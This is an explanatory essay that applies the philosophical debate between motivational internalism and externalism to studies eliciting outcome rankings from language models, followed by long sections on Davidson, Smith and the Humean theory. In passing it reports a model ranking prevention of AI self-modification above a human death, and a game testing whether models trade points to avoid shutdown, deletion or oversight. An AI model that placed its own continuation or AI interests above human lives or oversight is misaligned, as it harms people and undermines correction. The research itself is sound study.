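# Motivational internalism and externalism as competing predictions for language model behavior

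## What does it mean for a language model to rank outcomes?

Motivational internalism and externalism are rival views in moral philosophy about how judgment relates to motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges one thing better than another is, just by making that judgment, at least slightly motivated to pursue it. Externalists hold that the motivation has to come from a separate desire, which the person may lack, so someone can sincerely judge that giving to famine relief is better than buying a boat and have no motivation to give. Philosophers developed the dispute with humans in mind, but it can now be applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models give fairly consistent answers when researchers ask them which of two outcomes is better or which they prefer. The answers look like evaluative judgments, and researchers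 can check whether the models' other behavior matches them.

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model to choose between saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness and funding a museum, and the model picks the 1,000 people every time. In fresh conversations, she then asks the same model to write an essay for a competition. In half of the prompts, she adds that a sponsor will pay to save the 1,000 people if the essay wins. In the other half, the sponsor will pay for the museum. If the model writes better essays when lives depend on them, its ranking seems to motivate it. If the essays are equally good, the model may only be reporting a ranking that doesn't affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran experiments of nearly this form in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* and found no reliable gain in quality. They stress that a set of choices between outcomes establishes an evaluative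 ranking but doesn't show that the top-ranked outcome motivates anything.

### Training, judging and wanting

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, engineers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. In post-training, engineers train it further on sample dialogues and ratings of its replies until it reliably answers as one character, a helpful assistant. That character is the model's persona, and a question that uses "you" is addressed to the persona.

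A model's ranking of outcomes could come from either pre-training or post-training. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the pre-training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the post-training ratings come from many annotators who may apply different standards to the same pair of replies. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that post-training mostly changes style and leaves the values learned in pre-training largely in place. The ranking may also only reflect what people tend to write. People often write that lives matter more than buildings, and a model that predicts their writing well will produce the same verdict whether or not anything in it favors lives.

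Some vocabulary from philosophy helps to state what is at issue. An evaluative judgment is the state of taking one thing to be better than another, or good, or what ought to be done. A desire is a state that disposes its bearer to bring something about. Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, and a heating system gives a rough picture of the contrast. If the thermometer shows 15 degrees and the room is at 20, the thermometer is wrong and needs correcting. If the thermostat's dial stands at 20 and the room is at 15, nothing is wrong with the dial; the boiler comes on and changes the room. Beliefs should match the world, as the thermometer should. With desires it is the world that has to change. (The philosopher Michael Smith built an argument on this contrast, to the effect that motivation always requires a desire.)

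Evaluative judgments resemble both the thermometer and the dial. "Saving the 1,000 people is better" looks like a claim that could be correct or mistaken, as a thermometer reading can be. But if somebody says it and is then indifferent when given the chance to save them, many people will doubt that they meant it, which makes the judgment seem more like the dial's setting. Internalists and externalists disagree about how to account for both resemblances. An outcome ranking is only a pattern in a model's answers, and whether a model has judgments or desires at all is a separate dispute.

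### From answers to numbers

The usual method of eliciting a ranking comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), the paper that started this line of work. It describes 500 outcomes in short sentences. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak") and others are enormous ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%", or an asteroid devastating the Earth). Each prompt presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may reply only with a letter. The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 possible pairs, so an algorithm picks the informative ones, mainly pairs whose outcomes look close in value or have had few comparisons so far.

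Because many models favor one letter, the researchers present each pair in both orders, typically ten times per order. Suppose a model answers "A" in all ten runs when the 1,000 people are option A, and in all ten when the museum is option A. It has then chosen the people in 10 of 20 comparisons, a probability of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as indifference, which the model can't express directly because the format forbids a tie. Their evidence is that averaging over the two orders makes the rest of the model's choices considerably easier to predict.

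Next comes the fitting. A Thurstonian model (after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone) treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². At every comparison the chooser draws one value for each outcome and picks the higher. The probability that outcome i beats outcome j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Take the 1,000 people to have a mean of 1.2 and the museum a mean of 0.4, with a variance of 0.5 each. The difference of the means is 0.8, the square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79. So the model should pick the people in roughly 79 comparisons out of 100. If the variances were 2 each, the same gap in means would be divided by 2, and Φ(0.4) is only about 0.66.

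Researchers fit the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. The fitted means are the elicited utilities. They have no natural zero, since adding 100 to every mean changes none of the predictions. To test the utilities, researchers leave some comparisons out of the fitting and check how well the utilities predict those choices. Zhou and Ackerman did this in 2026 with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the omitted choices on average.

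At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token and samples one with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this sampling rule is mathematically identical to the logit model that economists use for human choices, in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. A one-token answer therefore also has the form of a utility comparison, and one can read the "utilities" directly from models with open weights.

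The identity is exact, but it holds for every token a model produces, including the "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France, so it can't by itself show that the scores measure anything like wanting. The pairwise method can also be applied to any subject. Chawla and colleagues gave seven models the same kind of forced choice about jokes ("Which joke is funnier?"), moral dilemmas, the half-lives of isotopes and the populations of American cities. For one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, a single ordering was enough to describe the choices about whom a runaway car should hit, and the same was true of the choices about half-lives. The half-life result doesn't suggest that Gemma wants some isotopes to last longer. A good fit shows that the answers line up along one scale, which may be a scale of value, size or humor.

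### How steady are the rankings?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and found that the answers became more consistent as the models became more capable. Larger models were more decisive, and their choices changed less often when the options swapped places. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices that had been left out of the fitting. The paper uses these utilities to derive exchange rates, including its most quoted finding, that GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

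They also tested whether the utilities predict a model's answers outside the A-or-B format. They asked open questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the free answer named the outcome with the highest elicited utility. It did so more than 60% of the time in the largest models and 36.6% of the time in a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence that the ranking holds across different ways of asking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking guides conduct, as they suggest it does, because the model gives up nothing by naming a painting and no painting is actually saved.

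The same paper reports that the rankings barely changed when the question was translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, used new option labels or came after long stretches of unrelated software logs. Trhlik and colleagues objected that none of these changes alters the task the model is doing when it answers. They asked five models to choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with those the models made when asked the question alone. With 50 outcomes, the broad order largely held, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving lives still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money still ranked above debt. However, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

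These changes in ranking can matter. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI's self-modification ranked above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Exchange rates were even less stable than rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios depend on which outcome is assigned zero utility, here "no change", and can become extremely large for outcomes close to it, so the median is more reliable than the extreme cases. The bare question is not a neutral baseline either, since its rankings were the second most divergent of the five contexts.

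It is hard to say what changes between contexts. A model writing a Reddit post may weigh the outcomes differently, or it may weigh them as before and pick what a Reddit user would pick. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open, and their claim about the measurements doesn't depend on it. The distinction matters a great deal for the dispute about motivation, because a guess about somebody else's verdict is not one's own evaluative judgment, and neither internalists nor externalists expect such a guess to motivate anyone.

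Chawla and colleagues argue that even under one fixed wording, a model's inconsistencies are too structured to be noise around a single ordering, and that a mixture of several orderings often predicts its choices better. Their statistical test assumes the same kind of noise for every item. The Thurstonian formula above gives each outcome its own variance, so one very noisy outcome can violate the rule they test even if the model has only one ordering. But unequal variances can't explain some of their examples. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, and no assignment of means and variances can produce this cycle of majority choices. If several orderings coexist in a model, "the" ranking is an average of them, and it isn't obvious that an average could motivate the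 model.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports the most skeptical result, using a game instead of paired outcomes. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many as it can. In five versions, picking 3 also brings the model a penalty, which may be less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with severity graded from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns it free time. A model that cares about the penalty should give up points once the penalty is severe enough. Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, only 5 showed what the paper counts as meaningful coherence, 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none. The paper concludes that current systems lack a unified preference structure.

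That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A model that always picks 3 is counted among the 26, even though it is perfectly consistent and did what the prompt told it to do. The criteria for a stronger rating are also strict. GPT-4o's rate of picking its usual option ranged from 0% to 100% as the threat of deletion varied, but this still counted as weak because the curve was not smooth. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the size of the stakes in all six versions. The experiment does show something narrower but useful, that orderly answers about states of the world need not come with orderly trade-offs about a model's own fate.

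### "Better", "prefer" and "will do"

Part of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their prompts. "Which is better?" calls for an evaluative judgment, which need not refer to the speaker. "Which do you prefer?" calls for a report about oneself, and a sincere answer describes something close to a desire. "Which will you do?" calls for a decision, or perhaps a prediction, that can be checked against what the speaker then does. In people, these answers often differ. A tired father may judge that helping with homework is better than watching football, prefer to watch football, and end up doing the dishes.

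Mazeika and colleagues mostly ask what the model would prefer, though in the painting test they ask what it would do in an imaginary fire. Chawla and colleagues ask who should be sacrificed in moral dilemmas, which comes closest to asking for a judgment about what ought to be done. Mikaelson and colleagues ask the model to choose a move in a game, but only within a story about points. Asking a model to choose an outcome for a video script differs from all of these, because the choice may be about what belongs in the script.

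Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?", and the two resulting rankings correlated strongly. But neither question is about which option is better, and the model answers even the "select" question with a single letter that has no consequences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that models' preferences reliably predict the advice they give but do not consistently carry over into how well they perform tasks.

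Whether an experiment can test internalism against externalism depends on how the researcher words her question to the model. Internalism is a thesis about judgments that something is better. If she asks the model which outcome it prefers, and it then works no harder for that outcome, she has found a gap between a reported preference and conduct. Internalists can reply that she never elicited a judgment. Externalists can't count the result in their favor either, because they too expect a real preference to have some effect on conduct, and would suspect that the report was false. If the model does work harder, the result doesn't count against externalism, which holds that desires are what move people. An experiment can distinguish the two views only if it asks which outcome is better, measures conduct, and has some independent way of telling whether a desire was also present.

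The researcher with the museum could therefore begin her experiment by asking the model which outcome would be better, or which one it prefers. She would be testing a different claim with each question, using the same pair of essays. She could also ask whether the model will write a better essay for the 1,000 people. A "yes" would be a prediction about its own output, which a judge could check by reading the essays without knowing which was which.

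## What does judgment internalism claim?

When the researcher with the museum asks a model which outcome would be better, she touches on judgment internalism. Philosophers usually state this thesis for moral judgments about one's own acts. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, start from a simple version that comes to this:

Necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it.

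"Judges" refers here to a state of mind and not to a remark, so a thief who tells the court that stealing is wrong, without believing it, is no counterexample. Parallel theses cover judgments that something is wrong or good. (Philosophers also use "internalism" for the view that nothing can be a reason for someone unless it could motivate her. That view is about reasons, and a person could hold it without holding anything about judgments.)

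The words "at least somewhat" make the thesis weaker than it may sound. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to visit her father in hospital and goes to a party instead. Simple internalism requires only that she had some motive to visit him, which her wish to go to the party outweighed. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, complains that critics forget this when they cite people who fail to act on their judgments. What somebody does reveals only her strongest motive. Asking about her weaker motives doesn't help much, because people are bad at reporting motives too weak to produce action, and a motive need not feel like an urge. Eggers is defending the thesis, but the same points make it hard to test, since almost any conduct is compatible with an outweighed motive.

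The word "necessarily" makes the thesis stronger than the claim that moral judgments usually motivate people, which nearly everyone accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, externalists can even accept that the connection rests on deep features of human nature, as long as it is contingent. Similarly, every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, although nothing about being a heart requires it. Externalism could therefore be true even if every moral judgment came with a motive, but a single real moral judgment without any motive would refute simple internalism. Most internalists take the necessity to be conceptual, part of what it means to make a moral judgment. A few, such as Jesse Prinz, instead defend internalism on empirical grounds, as part of a psychological theory that treats moral judgments as dispositions to react emotionally.

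### Weaker versions

Most internalists now think that the simple version is too strong. A man with severe depression may judge that he ought to play with his children and, as far as anyone can tell, not be moved at all. Conditional internalism allows for him by adding a condition, C:

Necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, if she is C.

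Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard take C to be practical rationality. In Smith's account, to judge that one ought to do something is to believe that one has reason to do it. Someone who believes this and isn't moved is failing by her own standards, so the depressed father is to that extent irrational, though he may well be sincere. Others, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, take C to be normal psychological functioning. They think of a moral judgment as a disposition to act, which can be present without showing itself, just as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. John McDowell and others take C to be something more demanding, a developed moral sensitivity that lets a person see what a situation requires.

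A badly chosen condition makes the thesis empty. If "normal" only means "moved by one's moral judgments", conditional internalism amounts to the claim that people who are moved by their judgments are moved by them, which no externalist would deny. Björklund and colleagues therefore ask internalists to describe C independently and to explain why judgments should motivate anyone who meets it. Anyone applying the thesis to a language model must also say what rationality or normal functioning would be in a model.

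Deferred internalism loosens the connection in another way. Imagine a woman who says that a life of service is good and who used to live by this, but who no longer cares about anyone except herself. It seems natural to say that she still holds her old opinion and has lost the motivation. Now imagine someone who says the same thing and has never cared about other people at any time. It is less clear that she really thinks a life of service good. The contrast suggests that a judgment can occur without motivation as long as the right background is in place:

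Judgment internalism claims that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation. On this view, when someone judges that she morally ought to do something, either she is at least somewhat motivated to do it, or her judgment is suitably connected with other moral judgments that are accompanied by motivation.

The connected judgments may be the person's own earlier ones or those of her community. Jon Tresan holds a communal version. Jamie Dreier's 1990 version requires either that the person was once morally motivated or that her judgments belong to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate people. (Eggers also counts Dreier among those who add a condition such as normality, which is compatible with this requirement.) The communal version draws on a thought experiment about a society whose members sort acts into "right" and "wrong" much as we do but have never been moved by the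 sorting. Tresan, Dreier and Matthew Bedke all expect us to hesitate to say that these people have moral opinions. Externalists reply that they can imagine moral judgments without any background of motivation, and Bedke answers that they are tacitly relying on one.

The communal version requires much less of an individual than simple internalism does. It allows a person to make moral judgments all her life without being moved by them, as long as the people around her are moved by theirs. If internalism is only this communal claim, one unmoved judge, human or artificial, is no evidence against it.

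### What the necessity belongs to

Philosophers have mostly wanted internalism as a premise for the conclusion that moral judgments are something like desires. The usual argument is that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and beliefs alone don't move anyone. Tresan thinks the premise doesn't support this conclusion, and uses planets as an analogy. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't call a ball of rock a planet unless it does. Nothing in the rock's makeup forces it to orbit anything. If the Earth drifted off into empty space, it would be the same rock but, by this definition, no longer a planet.

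A body counts as a planet only if it orbits a star, and a belief might likewise count as a moral judgment only if motivation accompanies it. (In Tresan's own version, the motivation has to be present in the believer's community.) The belief that lying is wrong could then be an ordinary belief with no power to motivate anyone, and the necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation would come from how we classify mental states. Tresan adds that the familiar intuitions support nothing stronger, because our rule for using the phrase "moral opinion" is enough to explain why we refuse to credit an entirely unmoved person with moral opinions.

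Ragnar Francén argued in 2020 that externalism has the same gap. In his view, it is consistent with moral judgments being attitudes that nobody can have without motivation, although externalists tend to conclude that moral judgments must be states one can have without being motivated. For comparison, a pet doesn't need a backbone, since some people keep tarantulas, but a particular pet may be a dog, and dogs are vertebrates by nature. Similarly, being a moral judgment might not require motivation, even if every state that is actually a moral judgment is of a kind that always motivates.

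If both arguments are right, the dispute between internalists and externalists doesn't settle what moral judgments are. This also limits what an experiment on a model could teach us. Even if we knew that a model makes evaluative judgments and that motivation necessarily comes with them, we still wouldn't know whether those judgments are beliefs, desires or something else.

### From "ought" to "better"

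An outcome ranking orders outcomes from better to worse, so the relevant form of internalism has to concern comparative judgments. R. M. Hare argued that such judgments have a special connection with action. Without one, he wrote, thinking one option the best and choosing another would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that Hare went on to conclude that whoever sincerely judges that she ought to do something now will do it, if she is physically and psychologically able to. This leaves no room for weakness of will, in which someone freely and intentionally does what she judges to be worse. People appear to do this often, for example when they stay on the sofa while thinking it would be better to mark a pile of essays.

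Donald Davidson tried to keep the special connection and weakness of will too. His paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) rests on two principles, which can be put like this:

P1. If someone wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she intentionally does one of them.

P2. If someone judges x a better thing to do than y, she wants to do x more.

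Suppose Anna judges that going to bed would be better than opening another bottle of wine. P2 implies that she wants to go to bed more than she wants to open the bottle. P1 then implies that if she intentionally does either, she goes to bed. But Anna calmly and intentionally opens the bottle. It seems that either one of the principles is false or Anna didn't make the judgment. Davidson was certain that people do act as Anna does, and he found both principles too plausible to give up.

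Davidson's solution is to distinguish two kinds of judgment Anna might make. While she deliberates, she judges that bed is better given her early start tomorrow, and that the wine is better given how pleasant the evening is. Each judgment is relative to a particular reason, so she can hold both without contradicting herself. She can also weigh all her reasons together and judge that bed is better given everything she has considered. Davidson insists that even this judgment is only about which way the reasons point. The encyclopedia compares it to the judgment of a detective who observes that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty.

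As Davidson understands it, P2 applies only to the unqualified conclusion that going to bed is better. Anna never draws that conclusion. She judges only that going to bed is better in light of all her reasons, and then she opens the bottle. This is consistent with P1 and P2, but she is still irrational because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all their available reasons.

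Many philosophers think this defense of P2 misdescribes people. Michael Bratman's character Sam is depressed and drinking wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of a conclusion, as the detective did, but P2 implies that he must have. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) calls Davidson's solution a mere rephrasing of the problem and rejects P2. *Akrasia, reasons, and causes* rejects P2 too, on the ground that the balance of a person's motives also depends on how much self-control she has.

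These objections succeed against P2 because it requires people to have a stronger desire for the option they judge better. Davidson called P2 "a mild form of internalism", but simple internalism is weaker. It requires only some motive, and Sam may well have a weak one to put the cork back. A comparative thesis consistent with Sam's case would be that anyone who judges x better than y is at least slightly motivated to choose x over y, though other motives may outweigh this one. An internalist who wants to make a claim about rankings does better to defend this thesis than P2.

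### Judging good without wanting, and wanting without judging good

Michael Stocker doubts that even a modest link between evaluation and motivation holds in general. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979) he argues that "complex psychic structures, such as mood, energy, and interest" mediate the relation between them. A nurse at the end of a double shift may think her patients' comfort exactly as important as she did in the morning, but no longer get up to help them. Such cases are strong evidence against P2. They refute simple internalism only if her motivation has gone completely, which is hard to establish for the reasons Eggers gives. Conditional internalists can also reply that exhaustion is a departure from normal functioning.

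The title of Stocker's paper raises the converse question of whether people can want what they don't judge to be good at all. The traditional answer is that they can't. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* describes this doctrine, the guise of the good, as the view that an agent can want something only if, and because, it seems good to her in some respect. Internalism goes from judgment to motivation and the guise of the good goes the other way. *Guise of the Good* points out that neither implies the other.

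Davidson nevertheless held a view of desire that brings wanting and judging close together. In his example, a cook adds sage to his stew because he wants to improve its taste. Davidson thinks the natural way to express this desire is with an evaluation such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." If wanting something were a way of judging it desirable, we would expect people to want more what they judge better, and P2 would need little further defense.

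Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, argues that wanting something is not a judgment that it is good. Small children want things long before they have any concept of something being worth wanting, so a desire can't simply be a belief that something is desirable. A subtler proposal is that a person who wants something regards it as good in the way that a person who believes something regards it as true, without needing a separate thought about goodness or truth. Velleman replies that a man who daydreams that he has won the lottery also regards this as true, in his imagination, but has not judged that he won. Belief counts as a judgment of truth because people regulate it by evidence in order to get the truth right. For desire to count as a judgment of value, people would have to regulate it in order to get right what is worth bringing about.

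Velleman suggests that desire aims at what seems attainable, not at the good. A person can wish for the impossible or hope that a letter has already arrived, but she can desire only what she thinks might still come about. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but he thinks it fits the facts better than the view that desire aims at the good.

This argument doesn't refute internalism, because every value judgment might bring a desire with it even if desires are not themselves value judgments. But it does remove the easiest defense of P2. It also means that pursuing an outcome doesn't show that someone judges it good. In an experiment, better essays for the 1,000 people would be evidence of motivation at most, and the researcher would need separate evidence of a judgment.

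### Acts and outcomes

Both the simple thesis and Davidson's principles concern actions that the person making the judgment could take, but most items in an outcome ranking are not such actions. The judgment that a world with less poverty would be better leaves open who should do what. Somebody can judge that it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 had never happened, and there is nothing for this judgment to motivate her to do. She can also judge an outcome better and refuse to bring it about. Most people think it better for one person to die than for five to die, but many of them would not kill the one to save the five.

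Internalists often intend their thesis to cover judgments about the value of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, introduces the idea as the claim that nobody could sincerely judge an act right "or a state of affairs good" and remain wholly unmoved. But this claim needs some qualification. A defensible version might say that whoever judges one outcome better has some motivation to promote it when she believes she can, though her objections to the means may outweigh or perhaps cancel this motivation. Arguments for the thesis about "ought" judgments don't automatically support this one. If moral judgments motivate because they are beliefs about what one has reason to do, as Smith thinks, then a judgment about an outcome should motivate only someone who also believes that the outcome's value gives her a reason to act.

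Eggers adapts a case from David Hume to make the step from outcome to act as short as possible. Hume imagined someone with no concern for others choosing between the prosperity and the ruin of nations, and thought such a being would be as unable to decide as a donkey between two pieces of wood. In Eggers's version, a man who thinks lying is wrong must choose between a world in which people are honest and one in which they often lie. He won't live in either world, nobody will witness the choice, and he has no compassion or prior desire to do what is right. Choosing takes only a word or the movement of a finger, so laziness can't affect the choice. Eggers thinks it plausible that the man will choose the honest world because it seems morally better to him. He argues that externalists must either say the man will be unable to decide or explain what other motive he has.

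Eggers admits that this stretches the original thesis. A judgment that lying is wrong now has to motivate the man to prevent other people's lies as well as to avoid telling his own. Eggers thinks this extension is in the spirit of internalism, and outcome rankings require it. Externalists could reply that the man was asked to choose, and if he is at all inclined to do as asked, he can use his opinion about lying to pick an answer. He would then choose the honest world without being motivated towards honesty.

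This reply matters more for language models than for Eggers's imaginary man. Eggers can stipulate that the man has no other motive, but we can't assume this of a chat model, because post-training has disposed it to answer whatever users ask. So although the pairwise prompts that Mazeika and colleagues used closely resemble Eggers's case, a model's forced choices between outcomes can't serve the same purpose as the choice of worlds in his argument.

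### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith's main argument for internalism, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), starts with what happens when people change their minds. It does not rely on imagining people who have moral judgments and no motives. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones believes that abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. Most people would now expect Jones to stay away from the protests. Smith says that motivation reliably follows moral judgment in this way, at least in people who are good and strong-willed, and that a theory of moral motivation should explain why.

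Internalists can explain Jones's change in motivation by the nature of the judgment. If judging an act right involves being motivated to do it, at least in a good and strong-willed person, then a new judgment brings a new motive. Externalists must explain the change by a desire that Jones had all along. Smith argues that this can't be a basic concern for unborn children, because such a concern would not disappear or change direction just because she had revised her opinion about what is permissible. He thinks the only desire that fits is a desire to do whatever is right, under that description. That desire would explain why she went to the clinic when she held her old opinion and stays home now that she has changed it.

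Smith then objects that good people care directly about the welfare of those they love, and about justice and equality. A good father, for example, comforts his daughter because she is upset. Something would be wrong with him if his basic motive were to do the right thing and he comforted her only because it was right. Smith calls caring about such things only as instances of rightness "a fetish or moral vice". He concludes that externalism is false because externalists have to attribute this motive to good people.

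Even if it works, the argument supports only conditional internalism, because it is only about good and strong-willed people. Internalists must also still explain what in the content of a moral judgment makes a good person's motivation follow it. The argument's weakest point is the claim that externalists have just one desire to appeal to. David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir have proposed alternatives, and many externalists deny that wanting to do right is a fetish in a person who also cares about her children directly. Smith himself reconstructed another argument for internalism from T. M. Scanlon's work and then rejected it, according to *Motivational Internalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on the subject.

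Philosophers remain almost evenly divided between internalism and externalism. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' results page, *Moral motivation*, lists 1,429 responses to the question on internalism and externalism. Of these respondents, 41.0% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.3% externalism, while 11.7% were undecided and 6.3% found the question too unclear to answer. A comparison with the 2009 survey shows a small shift towards externalism, with internalism falling from 34.9% to 29.6% and externalism rising from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These shares are lower partly because the comparison also counts people who said they didn't know the issue well enough.) The question was only "internalism or externalism?", so a philosopher who believes that every moral judgment motivates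 would have given the same answer as one who believes only that some moral judgments in a community must motivate.

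## What does the Humean theory of motivation add?

Someone can accept or reject internalism without saying what motivation consists of. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, motivation always requires both a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. When Omar puts a saucepan under a leak in his ceiling, he wants to keep the carpet dry and believes that the pan will catch the water. Without the desire, he would leave the pan in the cupboard, and without the belief, he wouldn't know what to fetch. The theory also holds that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", meaning that either can occur without the other. Someone else could share all of Omar's beliefs and not care about the carpet.

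Most of the controversy is about distinctness, because Humeans use "desire" very broadly. Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), imagines a philosopher voting on a new colleague. One candidate is an old friend and good company, and the other is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly picks the better philosopher because he believes that this would be good. A belief seems to have defeated a desire. Lewis replies that the voter also wants to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", meaning that he feels no enthusiasm for its object, but Humeans never claimed that only warm desires move people. The reply succeeds because Lewis counts whatever state moves the voter as a desire, which makes it nearly true by definition that motivation needs a desire. The reply doesn't settle whether the voter could have held his belief about what would be good without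 having the cold desire.

Internalists hold that evaluative judgments always bring motivation with them. Humeans hold that a belief cannot motivate without a distinct desire, and one can accept either view without the other. Simon Blackburn accepts both, since he takes moral judgments to be desire-like attitudes. David Brink is a Humean and an externalist, while John McDowell is an internalist who rejects the Humean theory. One could also reject both views, and hold that the belief that an act is right motivates some people without any help from a desire and doesn't motivate others at all.

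### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the theory its best-known defense. The argument is about motivating reasons, which are the psychological states that explain why someone acts, whether or not anything justifies the act. It relies on the contrast between states that should match the world and states that the world is to be made to match:

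1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

The premise about goals reflects how people explain actions. When we say Omar fetched the pan because he wanted to save the carpet, we are giving his goal. If a muscle spasm had made him knock the pan off its shelf, the movement would have had a cause but no goal. The next premise is that a goal isn't a representation of how things already are. If Omar aims at a dry carpet and finds a wet one, his aim isn't mistaken. Smith calls every such state a desire, so his sense of the word has to cover a patient who goes to the dentist and feels no attraction to the visit. He therefore treats desires as dispositions to act, with or without any feeling.

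Smith also explains the phrase "must fit" by what mental states tend to do. When Omar perceives that the carpet is wet, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear, while a desire that it be dry tends to persist and to dispose him to dry it.

One common objection is about the word "perceives". A straight stick looks bent in water, but people who know about refraction still believe it is straight. If perceiving that the stick is bent only means that it looks bent, then beliefs often survive contrary perceptions. If it means coming to believe that the stick is bent, Smith has used belief to explain belief. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) also starts from a standard objection to Smith's analysis, and proposes understanding direction of fit in normative terms instead. On a normative account, a mismatch with the facts is a fault in a belief but not necessarily in a desire.

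The normative account captures the contrast better, but it fits badly into Smith's argument. The premise about goals is supposed to explain what moves people to act, and a state that would not be at fault if the world differed from it need not move anyone. Smith needs a dispositional reading to connect goals with action. But he also seems to need a normative reading to distinguish desires from beliefs, because the dispositional reading doesn't rule out beliefs that dispose people to act.

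Even a sound version of the argument would show only that a desire is present whenever someone has a motivating reason, which is less than Humeans want. Some anti-Humeans agree with that conclusion but hold that a belief can produce the desire. Thomas Nagel, for example, thought that some desires are present only because a person has recognized a reason to act. If Omar remembers promising to water a neighbor's plants, he may come to want to water them just because he sees that he ought to. Philip Pettit, replying to Smith in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), objected that Smith had missed the central issue and had given no argument that would settle it in the Humeans' favor. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a stronger version of the theory that rules out Nagel's possibility by adding that reasoning can lead to a new desire only if it starts from an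 existing one. Smith's premises about direction of fit do not support this addition.

Humeans also argue from ordinary observation. Two people may both believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, while only one of them feels any inclination to do so. Anti-Humeans answer that the two probably differ in some other belief, or that the second person has a competing motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case against the Humean view, from Russ Shafer-Landau, in which a woman convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrolls in law school, and drops out when she discovers that she loves carpentry. Shafer-Landau thinks her false belief about what she wanted explains why she enrolled. Humeans reply that she really wanted something else, perhaps the prestige or her parents' approval. Neither case decides much, because each side can explain it by proposing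 a hidden belief or motive, and people's reports of their own motives are too unreliable to show which explanation is right.

### Three claims that seem not to fit together

The Humean theory makes trouble for anyone who also holds two other attractive views. Smith called the resulting puzzle "the moral problem". It arises from these claims:

- Evaluative judgments are beliefs.
- Evaluative judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.
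- Beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, which is a distinct state.

Suppose Omar judges that he ought to visit his sick aunt. If this judgment is a belief and can't fail to motivate him, then the belief guarantees him some motivation to go. Motivation requires a desire, so the belief guarantees a desire. But if beliefs and desires are distinct, no belief can guarantee a desire.
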